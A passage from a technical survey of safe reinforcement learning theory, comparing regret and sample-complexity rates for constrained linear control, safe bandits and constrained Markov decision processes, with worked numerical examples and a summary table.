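Schiffer and Janson (2025), in a second paper, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, remove the condition on the noise. They prove $\sqrt T$ regret against the best truncated linear controller for any subgaussian noise (noise whose extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's, or rarer). They argue that tight limits force enough corrections to supply data, while loose limits hardly affect the best controller and so add little regret.

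In the scalar example, suppose the noise is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it a variance of 1, and the limits are $\pm D$. Under the unconstrained optimal controller, the state never exceeds $1.73/(1-0.382)=2.80$ and the expected next position never exceeds 1.07, so the limits have no effect if $D$ is above 1.07. If $D$ is well below 1.07, the controller has to make frequent corrections, and the agent learns from them.

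The difficult case is a $D$ just below 1.07, where corrections are too rare to teach the agent much but still cost something. The algorithm explores for about $\sqrt T$ steps, which leaves a model error of about $T^{-1/4}$, and uses this model to decide whether the limits are tight or loose. If they are loose or nearly so, it applies the unconstrained controller and corrects it where necessary. Corrections then occur in at most a share of about $T^{-1/4}$ of the steps, and each costs at most about $T^{-1/4}$ extra. The total is

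$$T\cdot T^{-1/4}\cdot T^{-1/4}=\sqrt T .$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means that corrections occur in at most about 1,000 of 10,000 steps, each with a cost of about 0.1, for a total of about 100.

No algorithm can do better in general, because with very loose limits the problem is effectively unconstrained, and $\sqrt T$ is already the lower bound for that case. Schiffer and Janson give proofs but no simulations in the main text of either paper, so the size of the effect in a real system is still unknown. They expect the results to extend to limits on the action but leave the proof to future work.

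In a system with several dimensions, the agent may be unable to correct its course in one step. A car about to leave its lane can change its steering angle at once but needs time to change its position. Schiffer and Janson note that it isn't clear how to define safety for such systems when the noise is unbounded.

### Several dimensions

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieves $\sqrt T$ regret in several dimensions with Gaussian noise and a weaker constraint, which requires each limit to hold at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, an agent that exceeds a limit in 500 out of 10,000 steps on average can still comply. Regret is measured against the best stable linear controller under the same constraint.

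A chance constraint of this kind limits how widely the state varies. In the scalar example with noise of variance 1, the state exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5 per cent of the time. Under the optimal gain of 0.618, the standard deviation is 1.08, so a limit on the state of 1.78 or more has no effect. A limit of 1.70 requires a gain of 0.748 and raises the average cost from 1.618 to 1.665.

This example also confirms the margin argument. If the agent aims for 1.69 instead of 1.70 to be safe, its cost rises by a further 0.017, and with half that margin it rises by 0.008. This increase is therefore close to linear in the margin, even though the cost function is quadratic.

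The algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues first finds the covariance matrix of states and actions that has the lowest cost under the most favourable model. It then mixes this matrix with that of a known safe controller until the limits hold with enough margin for model error. The agent moves towards the new target slowly, because the actual covariance lags behind a change of controller and the limits apply at every step. The safe controller must be linear, stabilise the system and satisfy the limits with room to spare.

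Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of constraint made the analysis easier. For limits that must hold under every disturbance, the best rate they report in several dimensions is still $T^{2/3}$.

### Safe bandits

A linear bandit has no state, so it isolates the effect of the safety limit. In each round, the agent picks a list of numbers as its action and receives a reward that is an unknown linear function of those numbers, plus noise. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) adds an unknown linear limit that must hold in every round with high probability. The agent first tries random actions from a small set it knows to be safe, then picks the action with the highest plausible reward among those it can certify as safe.

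The regret bound depends on where the best action lies. If it lies inside the safe set, at a distance $\Delta$ from the safety limit, the agent can certify that the action is safe once its estimation error is below $\Delta$. This takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ measurements, for example 100 for $\Delta=0.1$. After that, the limit no longer keeps the agent from choosing the best action, and the regret grows as $\sqrt T$. If the best action lies on the limit, the agent always has to keep a margin from it, and the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$.

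But an optimum on the limit doesn't by itself rule out $\sqrt T$. Let $w_t$ be the uncertainty about the action that the agent takes in round $t$. As with the surprises described earlier, each uncertain measurement adds information, so the sum of the $w_t^2$ grows only slowly. If the loss in each round is proportional to $w_t$, the total is at most of order

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t\le\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t^2}.$$

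If the squared widths add up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, the widths add up to at most 1,000. The agent can achieve this by choosing the action that looks best under the most favourable model and shortening it until it is certainly safe. Shortening an action to 80 per cent of its length doesn't change its direction, so the agent still learns about the limit it wants to approach. Hutchinson and colleagues took the idea of scaling back optimistic actions from the bandit literature.

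A safety limit can also end exploration altogether. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020) study a bandit in which each action has a fixed reward that a single try reveals. The agent may randomise among actions, but in every round its expected reward, given what it knows, must be at least 0, the reward of a safe action.

In their example, four actions have expected rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can't try the third action alone, but it can choose the third with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3, because the expected reward of that mix is exactly 0. If it tries the first two actions before the others and both turn out negative, it has no positive action to balance the other two and must choose the safe action forever. The probability of this is only about 0.4 per cent.

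The agent should therefore use its promising actions to offset the expected losses from testing the others. Bahar and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how the unpromising actions compare, pairing any promising action with the most promising of the unpromising ones is optimal in the long run. Once the agent finds a positive reward, it can safely test every other action. If one action has a known reward of 1, for instance, the agent can test another with an expected reward of −1 by choosing each with probability 1/2, which takes two rounds on average.

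### Finite decision processes

In a constrained Markov decision process, the limit applies to expected total cost, so an agent can create a margin by sometimes following a policy it knows to be safe. Let the limit be $C$ and the expected cost of the safe baseline policy $C_b$. If the agent's preferred policy could exceed the limit by $w$, the agent has to use the baseline with probability

$$\frac{w}{C-C_b+w}.$$

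With $C=5$, $C_b=1$ and $w=0.5$, this is 11 per cent, but it rises to 50 per cent if $C_b$ is 4.5. The margin therefore has a small effect only if $C_b$ is well below $C$. A state-wise limit, which must hold at every step, doesn't allow this kind of mixing.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, prove a regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes, with every episode's policy within the limit with high probability. Their agent knows a safe baseline policy and its expected cost. It follows the baseline until its estimates are accurate enough, then plans with a favourable model, a bonus for rarely tried actions and a cautious estimate of the constraint cost. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret bound is of order

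$$\frac{S H^3}{C-C_b}\sqrt{AK}.$$

In the paper's comparison, OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that allows violations while it learns, has a bound of order $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$. Avoiding those violations multiplies the bound by $H/(C-C_b)$ but doesn't change its dependence on $K$. In the paper's two main simulations, $C$ is half of $H$ and the baseline uses a fifth of $C$, so this factor is 2.5.

The initial phase can be much more expensive. Its length is of order

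$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(C-C_b)^2}.$$

One simulation models a device that buffers streamed media and may use a fast connection only part of the time. It has 21 buffer levels, two actions and episodes of ten steps. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes in which the agent only follows the baseline, so its regret grows in proportion to time during them.

The simulations, averaged over 20 runs, showed the same pattern. DOPE never violated the limit, and its regret grew linearly at first and then as a square root. OptCMDP reached the slower growth sooner on the streaming task, but it violated the limit significantly while learning. An earlier safe algorithm, OptPess-LP, stayed in the linear phase much longer because, according to Bura and colleagues, it was so conservative about the constraint that it kept choosing the baseline. Two algorithms with the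 same rate in $K$ can therefore perform very differently over any run of practical length.

The number of samples also depends on whether the final policy has to meet the limit exactly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) compare the two cases in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, for an agent that can sample any state and action. If the policy may exceed the limit by a small $\varepsilon$, the number of samples per state and action is of order

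$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

the same as without a constraint. If it must meet the limit exactly, the number is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is how far below the limit the safest policy stays. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for the exact case, so here the extra cost is unavoidable.

The mixing argument explains the difference. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$, so the total return is at most 10, and that $\zeta=2$. A margin of $m$ requires the agent to use the safest policy about $m/2$ of the time, which can reduce the return by up to $5m$. To keep this loss within $\varepsilon$, the margin can be at most $\varepsilon/5$. Estimating the constraint costs five times as accurately takes 25 times as many samples, which is also the ratio between the two formulas.

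Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion for reward-free learning, where the agent first explores without a reward function and must then be able to plan for any reward it receives later. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, they prove that an agent with a known safe baseline policy can explore without violating the safety constraint and needs as many samples as existing unconstrained methods, up to constant factors. But those methods don't have the baseline policy. The result also doesn't account for reward lost while collecting the samples.

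These results rely on resets or on sampling any state at will. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) study a single run with long-run average reward and cost in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*. For ergodic processes, where every policy keeps visiting all the states, they prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps and total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on $T$. For a broader class, in which some policies may never reach parts of the process, their efficient algorithm has regret and total violation of order $T^{2/3}$, and a computationally inefficient version reduces both to order $\sqrt T$. None of these guarantees rules out violations, so they suit a budget for energy or wear better than a limit that prevents a crash.

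### Why the rates differ

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. For sampling on demand, the rate is the number of samples for each state and action.

| Setting | Constraint | Known at the start | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, several dimensions, bounded noise | Holds under every disturbance | Rough model with error bounds | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Linear control, one dimension, subgaussian noise | Expected next position stays within limits | Ranges for $a$ and $b$, safe controller | $\sqrt T$ |
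| Linear control, several dimensions, Gaussian noise | Holds at each step with a stated probability | Safe and stable linear controller | $\sqrt T$ |
| Linear bandit, optimum inside the limit | Holds in every round | Some safe actions | $\sqrt T$ |
| Linear bandit, optimum on the limit | Holds in every round | Some safe actions | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Finite process, episodes | Expected cost in every episode | Safe policy and its cost | $\sqrt K$ |
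| Finite ergodic process, one run | Average cost, with bounded total violation | All policies visit all states | $\sqrt T$ |
| Finite process, sampling on demand | Small violation allowed | Access to every state | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Finite process, sampling on demand | No violation allowed | Access to every state | $1/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

The $T^{2/3}$ entries are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they don't rule out a better algorithm or conflict with $\sqrt T$ results elsewhere. The $\sqrt T$ rate requires the agent to keep receiving data about the limit while operating at it. In one-dimensional control, corrections provide these data. Nobody in this literature has yet shown that ordinary operation provides enough data when there are several dimensions and the limits must hold under every disturbance.

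The two conclusions about sample complexity concern different constraints. Vaswani and colleagues compare a final policy that must be exactly safe with one that may be slightly unsafe, and place no limit on how the agent collects its data. Huang and colleagues compare safe with unrestricted data collection. Safe exploration can therefore require almost no extra samples even when requiring an exactly safe final policy adds many.

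Rates in $T$ or $K$ also don't show how far the baseline's expected cost is below the limit. If the baseline in the streaming task had an expected cost of 4.9 instead of 1, with the limit still at 5, DOPE's regret would still grow as $\sqrt K$, but its regret bound would be 40 times as large and the bound on its initial phase 1,600 times as long.
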